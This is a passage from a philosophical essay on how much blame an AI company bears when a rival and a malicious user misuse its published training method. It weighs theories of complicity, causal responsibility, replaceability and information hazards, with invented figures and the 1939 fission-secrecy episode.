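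Ann therefore creates a total risk of 90.5%. Suppose Ben turns out to be the one who acts, and the harm occurs. Ben imposed a risk of only 5%, so if his act still seems worse than Ann's, probability can't be the reason.

Someone who favours the modest explanation could answer that Ben's conduct isn't worse, because Ann made the harm almost certain and it was only luck that the less dangerous person acted. Firm A could be in Ann's position if its paper reached companies even more careless than Firm B.

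The contribution of a free choice is easier to see when the probabilities are equal. Blomberg, in *How to be morally responsible for another's free intentional action*, imagines that Stringer wants Mouzone dead. In one version, Stringer shoots at Mouzone with an 80% chance of killing him. In the other, Stringer truthfully tells Omar that Mouzone murdered the person Omar loved, knowing there is an 80% chance that Omar will decide to take revenge and succeed. Omar could resist the desire for revenge but freely chooses to kill Mouzone.

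Blomberg thinks Stringer is fully to blame for the killing in both versions. People directly control only their own decisions and bodily movements. Stringer moves his finger in one version and his lips and tongue in the other, both times to bring about Mouzone's death, which follows as he planned. If he is responsible for what results from moving his finger, it is hard to see why he should be less responsible for what results from speaking. Omar is also fully to blame.

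Unlike most enablers, Stringer wanted someone dead. But Kadish describes two cases where the enabler doesn't intend any harm. One pistol coach recklessly holds target practice beside a footpath, and a student accidentally shoots a walker. Another coach chooses a safe place, but she knows that a student has threatened to kill someone who often goes there, and the student carries out the threat. Kadish says that if both coaches took the same risk, they are equally culpable as far as consequences go. Someone who thinks murder is worse than an accidental death might blame the second coach more. The murderer's free choice doesn't make her less culpable on either view.

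These cases support the modest explanation more than Kadish allows. The father imposed less risk than the son, and people blame him less. When an enabler imposes as much risk as someone whose act leads to harm without anyone else doing wrong, it is hard to find a reason to blame the enabler less.

### What the later agent does to the enabler

Bazargan-Forward asks instead whether the later agent's conduct is worse because it involves the enabler. In a version of the bulldozer case, the construction worker remembers the keys he left behind and watches on a security camera as the vandal walks up. She can make him a contributor to the theft by using the keys, even though he can't make her steal the bulldozer.

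If she does, and then escapes, the owners of the wrecked property can demand compensation from the worker. She has used his mistake for a purpose he rejects and made him answerable for the result. Bazargan-Forward concludes that she wrongs the worker as well as the owners.

In a companion case, the worker forgets to lock the parking brake despite a forecast of gales, and the wind pushes the bulldozer into someone's property. He may be just as careless and owe just as much as in the vandal case, but the wind hasn't wronged him. The two cases also show why the vandal's second wrong doesn't excuse the worker. The wind also made him a contributor against his will, and that doesn't make his carelessness any less bad. Bazargan-Forward leaves open whether a later agent's free choice might reduce the enabler's blame for some other reason.

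The second wrong could affect what others may do to the later agent. Suppose breaking the later agent's wrist is the only way to prevent a harm, but would be slightly too severe if it protected only the victims. Bazargan-Forward thinks it could be justified because it would also save the enabler from becoming answerable for the harm. But a later agent doesn't always bear more responsibility than the enabler, who may have worse intentions, have a weaker excuse or impose a greater risk.

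One could object that the worker has only himself to blame, because he could have taken the keys home. Bazargan-Forward compares him to a woman who is tired of hiding from the gangs in her neighbourhood, goes out for ice cream and gets mugged. The muggers wronged her, even though she foresaw the mugging and could have stayed in. The comparison is imperfect because she endangered only herself, but it does show that people can be wronged in ways they could easily have avoided.

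Bazargan-Forward says that a later agent wrongs an enabler by using the enabler's act for a wrongful end that the enabler rejects. The drag race, in which the borrowed car hit a pedestrian, is a harder case for this view, because the borrower's aim was to race, which the owner had agreed to, and neither of them wanted anyone to get hurt.

It is similarly unclear whether Firm B misused Firm A's work. Firm A published its method so that others could build better models, and Firm B built one, but Firm A objects to Firm B selling it without adequate safeguards. The answer depends on whether Firm B's aim is described as building a better model or as getting to market quickly at other people's risk. The user clearly did misuse Firm A's work, since Firm A would reject an attack on hospitals however it was described.

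### Welcome, indifferent and forbidden uses

Bazargan-Forward's argument depends on what the enabler rejects, so it gives different results for enablers with different attitudes. Suppose a researcher publishes a hacking tool in the hope that someone will use it against a company the researcher hates. A stranger who does so wrongs the company but not the researcher, who wanted this to happen. If Blomberg is right about Stringer, the researcher can be fully to blame for the attack. Under the voluntary intervention principle, the researcher would escape responsibility because the researcher and the stranger never worked together. This is a strong reason to doubt the principle as a moral rule, whatever its use in court.

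Bazargan-Forward considers an enabler who cares little whether harm results. A man too lazy to dispose of his gun collection properly throws the guns out of his car window in a high-crime area, and someone picks one up and commits a murder. Bazargan-Forward says that the murderer has wronged this man too, but that the man can't complain without hypocrisy because he cared so little about anyone's safety.

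In the example, the man doesn't want anyone to use the guns. If he didn't care, there would be no end that he rejected, and it would be hard to say that the murderer had wronged him. Either way, he bears considerable responsibility. Bazargan-Forward thinks we could justifiably do much more harm to him than to a bystander if that were necessary to prevent the murder.

An enabler who forbids the harmful use has the clearest complaint against the later agent, but the prohibition reduces the enabler's own fault mainly if it makes misuse less likely, because someone enforces it or because people tend to respect it. Suppose Firm A releases the code for its method under a licence that requires safety testing, and Firm B ignores the licence. Firm B has both misused Firm A's work and endangered the public, but Firm A can't use that complaint to defend itself against the hospitals. Similarly, if the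 father tells his son to drive straight home, knowing that the boy never listens, the instruction makes the son's joyride worse but hardly improves the father's decision to give him the keys.

### A careless competitor

Firm B isn't a criminal and may sincerely want its model to do good. Hart and Honoré's principle can still cover it, because the principle applies to people who recklessly risk a harm as well as those who intend it. According to Moore's survey of Anglo-American law, a later act usually has to be intentional to break the causal chain, although reckless acts sometimes break it too. Merely negligent acts do not.

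A reckless person knowingly takes a serious and unjustified risk, while a negligent person fails to notice a risk that they should have noticed. So Firm A might escape responsibility if Firm B's managers knew that their tests were inadequate, but not if they carelessly believed that the tests were good enough. This distinction matters most when a model does harm without a malicious user.

It makes some sense to hold an enabler more responsible when the later agent doesn't understand the danger, as when someone leaves a loaded gun where a child can find it. But Firm A might have no way of telling whether Firm B's managers were reckless or negligent. It would have done the same thing with the same knowledge in both cases, so it is strange for its responsibility to depend on what those managers were thinking.

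Kadish thinks the enabler's fault is closer to the later agent's when the later agent is reckless. Someone who recklessly reveals a safe's combination to a burglar isn't a burglar, because he doesn't intend the theft. But the father and the son are at fault in the same way, since each knowingly took an unjustified risk with other people's lives. Moriarty, in *Encouragement to Reckless Wrongdoers*, calls this "compound recklessness", in which one person's heedlessness helps another commit a reckless offence.

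Williams disagreed about the father. He argued that the father was reckless in looking after the keys, not in driving, and had in essence only failed to prevent his son's offence. Kadish replied that the father had provided the means of committing it, and that the two kinds of recklessness were connected, since giving the son the keys was dangerous only because of how the son might drive.

Kadish's argument is the stronger one, and his reply also applies to Firm A. If publishing the method was reckless, it was because firms like Firm B were likely to build dangerous models with it. But publishing was reckless only if the risk was unjustified, and Firm A may have had good reasons to publish. Kadish wasn't calling for new criminal offences. He thought the United States already used criminal law far too much.

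### Many unknown users

Firm A may have no particular competitor or attacker in mind when it publishes. Suppose 10,000 people gain access to a dangerous method, and each independently has a 1 in 2,000 chance of using it to do serious harm. The chance that none of them does is 0.9995^10,000, or about 0.7%. So there is about a 99.3% chance that at least one will, even though each person is very unlikely to.

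Under the voluntary intervention principle, the enabler wouldn't be responsible for what any of these people freely chose to do, even if it knew almost for certain that someone would use its method to do serious harm.

Feinberg instead preferred the principle that the more we can expect someone's behaviour, the less likely it is to break the causal connection, even if it is voluntary. *Novus Actus and Beyond* interprets this as covering both what people generally do and anything the earlier agent had special reason to expect. On this view, the enabler remains largely responsible if misuse is nearly certain. Kadish similarly remarks that "people aren't all that unpredictable".

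Another of Feinberg's ideas, however, seems to reduce the enabler's responsibility. He thought that when very little is enough to set someone off, their own character explains most of what they do. If one person out of 10,000 with access attacks a hospital, that person probably needed little encouragement. But the attacker's character explains only why this person attacked and the others didn't. The number of people with access helps explain why an attack by somebody was so likely, and the enabler had some control over that number.

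But near certainty that someone will misuse the help isn't enough to make the enabler's act wrong. If one in a million people who buy a kitchen knife stabs someone, a company that sells ten million knives can be almost sure that some customer will, but each sale is no more dangerous than if it were the only one. The benefits grow with the number of customers too. Williams worried that a general rule against reckless help would make criminals of people who hire out cars or drive taxis, merely because they knew that a customer might have bad intentions. Kadish answered that such a rule would apply only when the risk was substantial and unjustified, and taking it was a gross departure from how a law-abiding person would behave.

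A company that sells knives can also expect each attacker to hurt only a few people, so the harm stays roughly in proportion to sales. If a method let a single user shut down hospitals across a country, one attack could outweigh the good done by thousands of other users. Even if almost everyone had used the method well, that would then be a weak defence for the enabler.

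## How large is the enabler's share, and does it shrink if others would have acted anyway?

Firm A's share of the blame for the attack on the hospitals might be almost as large as Firm B's, or so small that it hardly matters. Unlike the father with the car keys, Firm A can argue that someone else would soon have done the same thing anyway, because AI companies often work on the same ideas at the same time and another could have published the method.

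### Degrees of complicity

Chiara Lepora, of the aid organisation Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin developed a way to compare degrees of complicity in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013). They had humanitarian work in mind, where an aid agency may have to give supplies to a warlord because people will starve if it refuses.

In a short summary of the book, Lepora and Goodin (2017), in *On complicity and compromise*, define complicity as a secondary contribution to a wrong that someone else commits. The contribution has to be causal, or at least potentially causal. They distinguish it from weaker and stronger kinds of involvement:

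- Some people are involved in a wrong without contributing to it, for example because they keep company with the wrongdoer or pardon a wrong that is over. They may deserve blame, but not for complicity. They become complicit if their behaviour helps the wrong along, as when criminals strike again because they know a neighbour won't report them.
- Complicit people contribute to a wrong that someone else carries out. They may be following the wrongdoer's plan, or they may only know, or be in a position to know, that they are helping.
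- Co-principals carry out the wrong together, like a gang whose members hold the guns, keep watch and drive the car. Each of them is fully responsible for the result.

*Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a blog post about the book, gives the example of a researcher who develops a better facial recognition algorithm and so contributes to the harm that others later do with it. Consultants who install a tracking database for an oppressive regime, by contrast, are co-principals. Firm A is much more like the researcher.

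People can be complicit in a wrong without wanting it to happen. *Do Doctors Have a Responsibility to Challenge the Distorting Influence of Commerce* (Stanbury, Kerridge and colleagues, 2024) sets out the minimum conditions: they must act voluntarily, and they must know both that they are contributing and that what they are contributing to is wrong, or be culpable for not knowing. Firm A meets these conditions more easily for Firm B's careless release than for the hospital attack, because it knew that Firm B tested very little, but nobody was yet planning to attack a hospital when Firm A's paper came out.

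For anyone who meets the minimum, Lepora and Goodin offer a formula:

CB = (RF × BF × CF) + (RF × SP)

CB is how blameworthy the person is for complicity. RF is their responsibility for the contributing act, BF is the badness of the wrong, CF is the size of the contribution, and SP is how far they share the wrongdoer's purpose. RF, and therefore CB, is zero if they acted involuntarily or couldn't have known what they were contributing to.

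BF measures how bad the wrong is, not how blameworthy the wrongdoer is. In an example from Lepora and Goodin, Jim shoots a woman because Sam threatens to kill Jim's wife if he doesn't. Jim has done the worse thing, but Sam is more to blame, because Jim acted under duress. So on this account, Firm A's blame doesn't depend on whether Firm B's managers were reckless or merely negligent, provided the release was equally bad either way.

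CF combines several things, including how many choices still lie between the contribution and the wrong, and whether anyone can reverse the contribution. Publishing is distant from the wrong but hard to reverse. Another component, which Lepora and Goodin call centrality, is the proportion of the ways the wrong might come about, weighted by probability, in which the contribution would be necessary. If Firm A thinks there is a 70% chance that someone else would supply the method in time, it should expect its paper to be necessary in the other 30% of cases, which gives a centrality of 0.3. On this account, replaceability reduces an enabler's blame but can't remove it while there is a realistic chance that the contribution will be necessary.

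To illustrate the formula with invented values, suppose the attack has a badness of 100. Firm A has a responsibility factor of 0.8, a contribution factor of 0.3 and no shared purpose, so its score is 0.8 × 100 × 0.3 = 24. A researcher who publishes the same method hoping for an attack might have a responsibility factor of 1, the same contribution factor and a shared purpose of 50, for a score of (1 × 100 × 0.3) + (1 × 50) = 80. The scores have no natural unit, so they are meaningful only relative to each other.

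One weak point of the formula is that it adds shared purpose at the end, without multiplying it by the badness of the wrong. Sharing a shoplifter's purpose therefore adds as much as sharing a murderer's, unless the scale for shared purpose already accounts for how bad the purpose is.

A more serious problem is that the contribution factor may excuse small contributions too easily. Katz (2023), in *Consumer Complicity and the Problem of Individual Causal Efficacy*, points out that this factor discounts the badness of the wrong. He imagines Carla, who buys a dress from a huge retailer, knowing that enslaved children made it. Her purchase hardly affects the retailer, so the discount leaves her with almost no blame, although many people would say she shouldn't buy the dress. Katz suggests that her choice may also show disrespect for the children, however little it contributes, but he thinks this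 is closer to giving offence than to a clear moral wrong.

Even supplying a rifle can have low centrality if others supply rifles too. Lepora and Goodin discuss a firing squad of four marksmen whose bullets hit the victim's heart at the same moment. Each shot is "potentially essential", because it would have been necessary if the other three rifles had jammed. Suppose that four gunsmiths supplied the rifles, and that each rifle has an independent 1% chance of jamming. The chance that the other three all jam is 0.01³, or one in a million. If only centrality counted, each gunsmith would deserve almost no blame, although together they armed the whole squad. The marksmen can't use this excuse, because they are co-principals.

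### Taking part without making a difference

Christopher Kutz avoids this problem by basing responsibility on what people take part in instead of how much they add to it. As Katz explains the view, people act jointly when their ideas of a shared goal overlap enough and each does something meant to help reach it. Each then shares responsibility for the results, even if their own part made no difference. Kutz applies this to the bombing of Dresden by hundreds of planes in the Second World War. A crew member can't excuse himself by saying that the city would have burned anyway, and he may be responsible even if he opposed the raid and flew only to avoid a dishonourable discharge.

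This is stricter on people inside a project than on people outside it. An engineer who helped Firm B put its model on sale can't excuse herself by saying that her colleagues would have managed without her. Firm A, however, was competing with Firm B and had no part in its plans. If the two firms counted as acting jointly because both were working towards more capable AI, so would nearly everyone in the field, and they would all share responsibility for whatever any of them did. Katz makes a similar point about Carla, who wants a dress and isn't trying to help the retailer make a profit.

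Lawson (2013), in *Individual complicity in collective wrongdoing*, argues for a broader version, on which people are blameworthy for a collective harm if they knowingly participate in it, even if they don't causally contribute to it. This would cover Firm A only if publishing something that a rival will predictably misuse counts as participating in what the rival does. Katz, by contrast, holds that a person has to make some causal contribution to be complicit, but needn't make a difference to the outcome.

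By contrast, Luciano Floridi's *Faultless Responsibility* (2016) proposes that when many actions by people and machines together cause a harm, everyone causally relevant to it should by default bear full responsibility, whatever they intended and even if none of the actions was wrong in itself. There can be reasons to override this default. Floridi took the idea partly from strict liability, the legal rule that some people must answer for damage even if they weren't at fault.

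Floridi's proposal has some appeal where it is hard to trace a harm to one person's decision. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) describes how this happens with AI agents that break into computer systems. Several groups shape what such an agent does, including its users, the companies that make the underlying models and the developers who build tools around them, and its behaviour is hard to predict or explain. Making each group fully responsible at least stops them all from blaming one another. But Firm B's electricity supplier was causally relevant too, and it would be absurd to blame the supplier for the attack. Floridi's rule is more plausible as a way of deciding who should look into a harm and help prevent the next one than as a measure of blame.

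### Counting the changes

In *Responsibility and Blame*, the computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern propose a measure that falls between these views. They start from an election with eleven voters. If a candidate wins 6–5, each of the six supporters could have changed the result alone. If the candidate wins 11–0, none of them could have, but it would be odd to say that nobody's vote helped cause the victory.

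They give each cause of an outcome a degree of responsibility of 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes that would make the outcome depend on it. In the 6–5 election, k is 0 and each supporter scores 1. In the 11–0 election, five other voters would have to switch sides before one supporter's vote became decisive, so k is 5 and each supporter scores 1/6. Anything that wasn't a cause scores 0.

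Chockler and Halpern distinguish blame from responsibility, defining it as the degree of responsibility that someone should have expected before acting, given what they knew or ought to have known. Suppose ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, and only one rifle has live bullets, but none of them knows which. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

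Firm A's blame depends in the same way on what it expected. Suppose the firm considers it equally likely that no other laboratory, one other or three others are ready to publish the method if it doesn't. Its responsibility for an attack would be 1, 1/2 or 1/4 in these cases, which averages about 0.58. If it also thinks publishing has a 2% chance of leading to an attack, its degree of blame is about 0.012.

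The figures of 1/2 and 1/4 depend on how we treat a replacement who never had to act. Chockler and Halpern discuss Suzy and Billy, who both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock smashes it, and Billy's would have smashed it a moment later. Only Suzy's throw is a cause. If we make her throw decisive by supposing that Billy didn't throw, k is 1 and she scores 1/2. But if we may suppose that Billy threw and somehow didn't hit the bottle, nothing that actually happened has to change, so she scores 1.

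In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, Halpern (2014) accepts that people who model the same events differently can reach different results. He sees this as an advantage because it shows them what they disagree about. On the version that gives Suzy 1/2, Firm A's score would drop to 1/10 if nine other laboratories were ready to publish. So Firm A would become less responsible as its competitors improved, even if it published the same paper with the same effect.

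Some evidence suggests that people judge in roughly this way. The survey *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes an experiment in which people judged how responsible individual players were for their group's result in a triangle-counting game. Chockler and Halpern's measure predicted these judgements better than a simple test of whether the player had made a difference. But *Attributing Responsibility* (Gerstenberg and Lagnado, 2013) found that people sometimes hold someone responsible even when that person's contribution made no relevant difference.

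The measure is a poor guide to guilt, as one of Katz's examples shows. Ten thousand strangers each throw a rock at a man, all the rocks hit him at once, and any ten would have killed him. For one throw to be decisive, 9,990 other people would have to hold back, so each thrower scores 1/9,991 (about 0.01%). Hardly anyone would think that each thrower is only 0.01% as guilty as a lone killer. Chockler and Halpern don't claim that the measure tracks guilt. They deliberately leave out intentions and alternatives, and they suggest that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name.

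### "Someone else would have done it"

Jonathan Glover examined Firm A's defence in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). In his example, a scientist takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if his country didn't do this research, but says someone else will take the job if he turns it down. Glover, who judged actions largely by their consequences, took this argument seriously, because refusing the job protects nobody if a replacement would do exactly the same work. But he also thought people who argue like this tend to overlook side effects. For example, a replacement might be less capable, and taking the job might encourage others to do similar work.

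Glover was less patient with people who excuse themselves because their contribution is tiny. In his best-known example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village and each steals one villager's lunch, a bowl of a hundred beans. On their next raid, each bandit takes only one bean from each of the hundred bowls, and the villagers go just as hungry. Glover divided the harm among the bandits, so each is responsible for a hundredth of a hundred lunches, which is one lunch, the same as before.

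Dividing the harm works well when the contributions add up, as beans do. How to handle cases with more contributions than the harm requires is less clear. In one such case, from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. Given what the other did, neither shooter made things worse for him, but it can't be right that neither acted wrongly. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone. To avoid including bystanders, he counted only the smallest group of people such that, if they had all acted differently, the victim would not have been harmed.

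*Harm, responsibility, and enforceability* contains a larger case of this kind. Ten people independently put waste into a river, and the polluted water kills Sally. The waste from any five of them would have been enough to kill her. One polluter's waste becomes decisive only if five of the others hold back, leaving him and four others. So k is 5, and each polluter has a degree of responsibility of 1/6.

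Parfit's smallest group has six members, because Sally survives only if at least six people hold back. It consists of one polluter and the k others whose restraint would make that polluter decisive, so in threshold cases like this one, Chockler and Halpern's score is one divided by the size of Parfit's group. One difficulty for Parfit's test is that it doesn't single out one group, since any six of the ten polluters will do. But every polluter belongs to some of these groups, so none can claim to be a bystander.

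Holly Lawford-Smith disagrees with this way of thinking in her criticism of Barry and Øverland's claim that affluent individuals can enable harm to poor people abroad. As Barry quotes her, an individual's actions may combine with other people's so that together they enable harm, but this isn't enough for the individual to have enabled it. Lawford-Smith thinks that people are responsible for poverty only if they both caused it and had control over it, and one affluent person rarely has any such control. On this view, none of the ten polluters is responsible for Sally's death.

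Barry replies that people contribute to a harm if they belong to the set of people who actually bring it about. He thinks we would rightly scoff at a polluter who said that the other nine would have killed Sally anyway. There were five more polluters than necessary, but that can't free all ten from paying compensation. He also imagines ten countries deciding by majority vote whether to keep trade rules that harm the poor. Eight vote in favour when six would have been enough, so no single vote was necessary.

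Barry is surely right that each polluter is responsible. But an enabler usually leaves the victim worse off, and no single polluter did that to Sally. Barry leaves open whether harming someone who would have suffered the same harm anyway is morally equivalent to making someone worse off. So a person can agree with Barry and still think that a polluter who made the difference would be more responsible.

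What the others knew may also matter. *Being implicated* describes a large group who dispose of a paint solvent in a lake after a normally reliable source has told them that it isn't toxic. They put in enough to kill the fish many times over. Adam, who knows that it is toxic, adds a small amount that would have been harmless on its own. The paper argues that we can fittingly be indignant with Adam for his recklessness, but not for the death of the fish, because the rest of the group weren't at fault. Barry's account seems to give a different answer, since Adam's solvent was part of what killed the fish. If the paper is right, Firm A's responsibility for a harm to which many laboratories contributed depends partly on whether the others were careless too.

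The ten polluters all acted, whereas a would-be replacement hasn't yet. Barry covers this case with another example, in which Jill shoots Bob, and Andy's shot would have hit him if hers hadn't. Jill has still harmed Bob. Likewise, if Firm B used Firm A's paper, Firm A contributed to the attack even if another paper was on the way. The other paper does affect how much good Firm A could have done by keeping quiet. Rivals can weaken a company's reasons to hold back, but the company can't disown what it did. Whether rivals' progress can justify building dangerous systems is a separate question.

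Most published results matter less than Firm A's method, and one result among hundreds may have no noticeable effect. *Individual contributions to collective harm* (2019) describes Shelly Kagan's example of a shop that orders 25 more chickens each time it has sold 25. A customer who doesn't know how many the shop has sold has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order for 25 more, so buying one chicken leads on average to one death. Mark Budolfson objects that businesses often have buffers. In an example that Katz reports, a company makes 20,000 shirts a month, always sells between 14,000 and 16,000, and would change its plans only if it sold 18,000. One more sale therefore has almost no chance of changing those plans. If Firm B already has more ideas than it can try, one more minor paper likewise has almost no chance of affecting its progress.

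### Six months earlier

Even when a harm would have happened anyway, someone can make it happen sooner. Barry and Øverland imagine that Robinson drowns on his island in a lake because Tom and fifty others shovel garden waste into the water. Without Tom's waste, Robinson would still have drowned, but perhaps a few minutes later. *Individual contributions to collective harm* accepts that this delay would be a good reason for Tom to refrain, and objects only that in cases as large as climate change, one person's effect may be too small to matter.

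When one AI developer withholds a result, others usually find it eventually, so withholding delays the result without preventing it. The delay may be a matter of months, but its length varies, partly with how it is measured. Its value depends on what people do with the extra time.

Suppose that 120 hospitals are installing protection against attacks by AI, at a rate of 5 a month, starting when Firm A decides whether to publish. They will all have it after 24 months. If Firm A publishes, Firm B's model goes on sale in month 12. If Firm A keeps the method secret, Firm B works it out alone and the model goes on sale in month 18. Once the model is on sale, there is on average one successful attack for every 100 months that hospitals spend unprotected, adding up the months for all of them. These figures are all invented, and they have the following results:

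| | Firm A publishes | Firm A keeps the method secret |
|---|---|---|
| Model goes on sale | Month 12 | Month 18 |
| Unprotected hospitals at that point | 60 | 30 |
| Average number unprotected until month 24 | 30, for 12 months | 15, for 6 months |
| Total months at risk | 360 | 90 |
| Expected successful attacks | 3.6 | 0.9 |

Publishing cuts the time to prepare by a third, from 18 months to 12, but it quadruples the expected number of attacks. This is because twice as many hospitals are unprotected when the model goes on sale, and it then takes twice as long to protect them all.

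The extra 2.7 attacks all fall between months 12 and 18, when the model wouldn't otherwise have been on sale. Firm A's paper was necessary for an attack in month 15, but an attack in month 20 would have been just as likely without it. If we knew an attack had happened but not when, there would be a 75% chance (2.7/3.6) that it fell between months 12 and 18.

Chockler and Halpern reason in a similar way about a farmer whose insecticide raises a neighbour's chance of catching a cold from 20% to 30%. A cold costs the neighbour $300 in discomfort and lost work, so before anyone falls ill, spraying has an expected cost of $30. Once the neighbour has a cold, there is a one in three chance that the insecticide caused it, so the farmer's share of the damage is $100. This approach also gives a sensible answer for Firm A. Before publishing, the firm should compare the expected 2.7 extra attacks with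 the good that publishing will do. After an attack, it matters whether that attack was one of the extra ones.

In another version of the case, a second laboratory is going to publish the same method one month after Firm A. If Firm A alone had kept quiet, Firm B's model would have gone on sale in month 13, with 55 hospitals unprotected and 11 months to go, giving 302.5 months at risk and about 3.0 expected attacks. Firm A's silence alone would have prevented only about 0.6 attacks, or 16% of the total, and the second laboratory's silence alone would have prevented none, because Firm A's paper was already out. If both had kept quiet, they would have prevented 2.7. Judging each laboratory only by the difference it made alone leaves most of the extra harm unaccounted for, which is the mistake Parfit warned against.

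All this assumes that publishing doesn't help the hospitals. If their security staff could use Firm A's method to protect 10 hospitals a month from the start, all 120 would be safe by month 12, when the model went on sale. Publishing would then prevent the 0.9 attacks that secrecy would have allowed.

The theories disagree about how much the months matter:

| Account | What it counts | Result for Firm A |
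|---|---|---|
| Comparing outcomes | The difference Firm A made alone | 2.7 extra attacks, or about 0.6 if the other laboratory publishes a month later |
| Lepora and Goodin | How likely the paper was to be necessary, along with knowledge, badness and purpose | Less blame as a replacement becomes more likely, but rarely none |
| Kutz | Taking part in a shared project | No complicity in the attack, however many months Firm A saved Firm B |
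| Floridi | Causal relevance | Full responsibility by default, even for a single month |
| Chockler and Halpern | How close the paper came to being decisive | With no other laboratory, 1 for an attack in month 15 and 1/2 for one in month 20 |
| Barry | Belonging to the set that actually brought the harm about | A contributor in both months, if Firm B used the paper |

The score for month 20 is 1/2 because Firm B would have worked out the method by then, and one change, Firm B failing to do so, would make the paper decisive again.

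Comparing outcomes is the best guide for a company that is still deciding whether to publish, because it shows how the decision would affect the hospitals. It works badly as the only test of blame after an attack. Firm A would escape almost all blame because the other laboratory was only a month behind, even though Firm A knew the risk and Firm B used its paper. Barry's test handles this better, but it doesn't help determine how much responsibility a contributor has. For that, Lepora and Goodin's factors are more useful than their arithmetic, since it is easier to say that Firm A knew a great deal and was hard to replace than to put a number on either.

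### Shares that add up to more than 100%

For the attack in month 15, Chockler and Halpern's measure gives a score of 1 each to Firm A, to Firm B, which could have kept its model off the market, and to the user, who could have chosen not to attack. These scores add up to 3. The ten polluters' scores, at 1/6 each, add up to about 1.67.

Nothing is wrong with these totals. If a safe opens only when two people turn their keys, either person alone could have kept it shut. Each score describes how the result depended on one person, not that person's share of a fixed total.

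*Diffusion of punishment in collective norm violations* describes two ways of assigning responsibility to people who cause harm as a group. Under what it calls legal models, each person is as responsible as someone who caused the harm alone, while under discounting models each is less responsible because others took part. Lepora and Goodin take the legal approach to co-principals and discount the contributions of people who are merely complicit.

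The Shapley value, a method from game theory that Chockler and Halpern mention as a possible refinement, makes the shares add up to 100%. Each contributor's share is the amount they add when they join, averaged over every possible order of joining. Each of the ten polluters gets a tenth. If an attack needed Firm A, Firm B and the user, each gets a third. But if we also count the company that supplied Firm B's chips, and its chips were necessary too, everyone's share falls to a quarter, even though an extra supplier doesn't make the attacker less guilty.

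The method also gives strange results when one contribution replaces another. In the case of the two laboratories, it assigns about 1.6 of the 2.7 extra attacks to Firm A and 1.1 to the laboratory that published a month later, although Firm B never needed the second paper because it already had the technique.

Compensation is different because the shares do have to add up to the total loss. A hospital that lost £10 million shouldn't collect £10 million from each of three parties and end up £20 million better off. *Operational Agency* (2026), a proposal for tracing fault in AI systems, would divide liability according to what developers and users each contributed to the harm. It would place primary liability on a developer that released a model with safeguards known to fail under predictable conditions. A rule like this can settle who pays the hospital, but a company that pays a quarter of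 the compensation doesn't necessarily bear a quarter of the blame.

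## When does publishing a technique make its authors answerable for its use?

A paper can help its readers in several ways, some of which don't involve explaining the method. But the measures of responsibility above treat Firm A's paper as a single contribution that the attack either needed or didn't.

Readers who get the method can use it, and those who learn only which direction works still avoid paying for failed attempts. Suppose Firm B has ten ideas for better training, exactly one of them works, and each costs £20 million to test at full scale. Trying them in random order would take 5.5 tests on average and cost £110 million. If Firm A names the right idea, Firm B needs one test and pays £20 million. Even a paper that ruled out three of the wrong ideas would cut the expected cost to £80 million, because finding the right idea among seven takes four tests on average. And if Firm B hears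 only that one of the ten works, it may keep going after failures that would otherwise have made it give up.

A company that leaves the method out of a publication may still give something away. Authors are answerable for a publication if they owe the people it endangers an explanation of why they published. If they have a very good explanation, they did nothing wrong.

### Information hazards

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defined an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He sorted these hazards partly by the form the information takes. Four of his forms fit AI research well:

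- A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. Working code for a training method is similar.
- An idea hazard comes from a general idea without the details. Bostrom's example is the idea of making a bomb from nuclear fission, which might be all that a well-prepared developer needs. Sometimes it is enough to know that a thing is possible.
- An attention hazard comes from pointing at something already public. An attacker has countless options and gains from learning which ones worry the experts.
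- A template hazard comes from an example that others can copy, such as the way a successful firm organises its work.

Bostrom also distinguished enemy hazards, in which information strengthens someone who threatens us, from competitiveness hazards, in which it strengthens a rival who means no harm but weakens our position. A company might hide a method to avoid either hazard, so outsiders may struggle to tell whether it is protecting the public or its lead.

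Nick Bostrom's "Information Hazards" is meant only to catalogue the possible harms of knowledge, without weighing them against its benefits. Calling a paper an information hazard is therefore a reason to think about whether to publish it, not a reason to suppress it. Attention hazards are so common that someone who always avoided them could never warn anyone of a danger.

Keeping a technique secret also has risks. Bostrom points out that someone who notices an attempt to hide an idea may infer that the idea is valuable. He also imagines a country that is far ahead in weapons research but can't keep its secrets well enough to stay more than about one generation ahead of its enemy. If it invents new weapons faster, its lead stays the same and both countries reach more destructive weapons sooner. An AI company in that position could speed up its rivals without publishing anything, because its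 results would leak through departing staff and products that others take apart.

### Szilard's request

In 1939, physicists had to decide whether to publish their work on fission. In January, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann reported from Berlin that uranium bombarded with neutrons produced a much lighter element, and other physicists soon realised that the atoms were splitting. If each split released enough new neutrons to split more atoms, a chain reaction was possible, and perhaps a bomb. In early February Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris suggesting that they might keep such results out of the journals, because he feared what Nazi Germany would do with them.

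Joliot's team reported in March that the splitting did release neutrons. Szilard and his colleagues still delayed their own papers and asked physicists in other countries to do the same. In April Joliot and his colleagues cabled that the proposal was reasonable but came too late, since the American press had already heard about similar work. Joliot also believed in open science and wanted to be first. The Americans then published, and Joliot's team followed with an estimate of how many neutrons each split released. Within days, scientists in Germany wrote to their government about nuclear explosives.

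Szilard's plan needed everyone to cooperate, so one refusal defeated it. Joliot couldn't plead ignorance, because Szilard had told him what he feared. Joliot's excuse was that the information was coming out anyway. That was partly true when he said it, and his decision to publish made it much truer.

Restraint worked better from 1940, when war had made the danger obvious and American physicists set up a committee to hold back sensitive papers. But it also alerted the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov, who noticed in 1942 that American and British papers on fission had stopped appearing, guessed the reason and wrote to Stalin to urge work on a bomb.

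### What researchers should foresee

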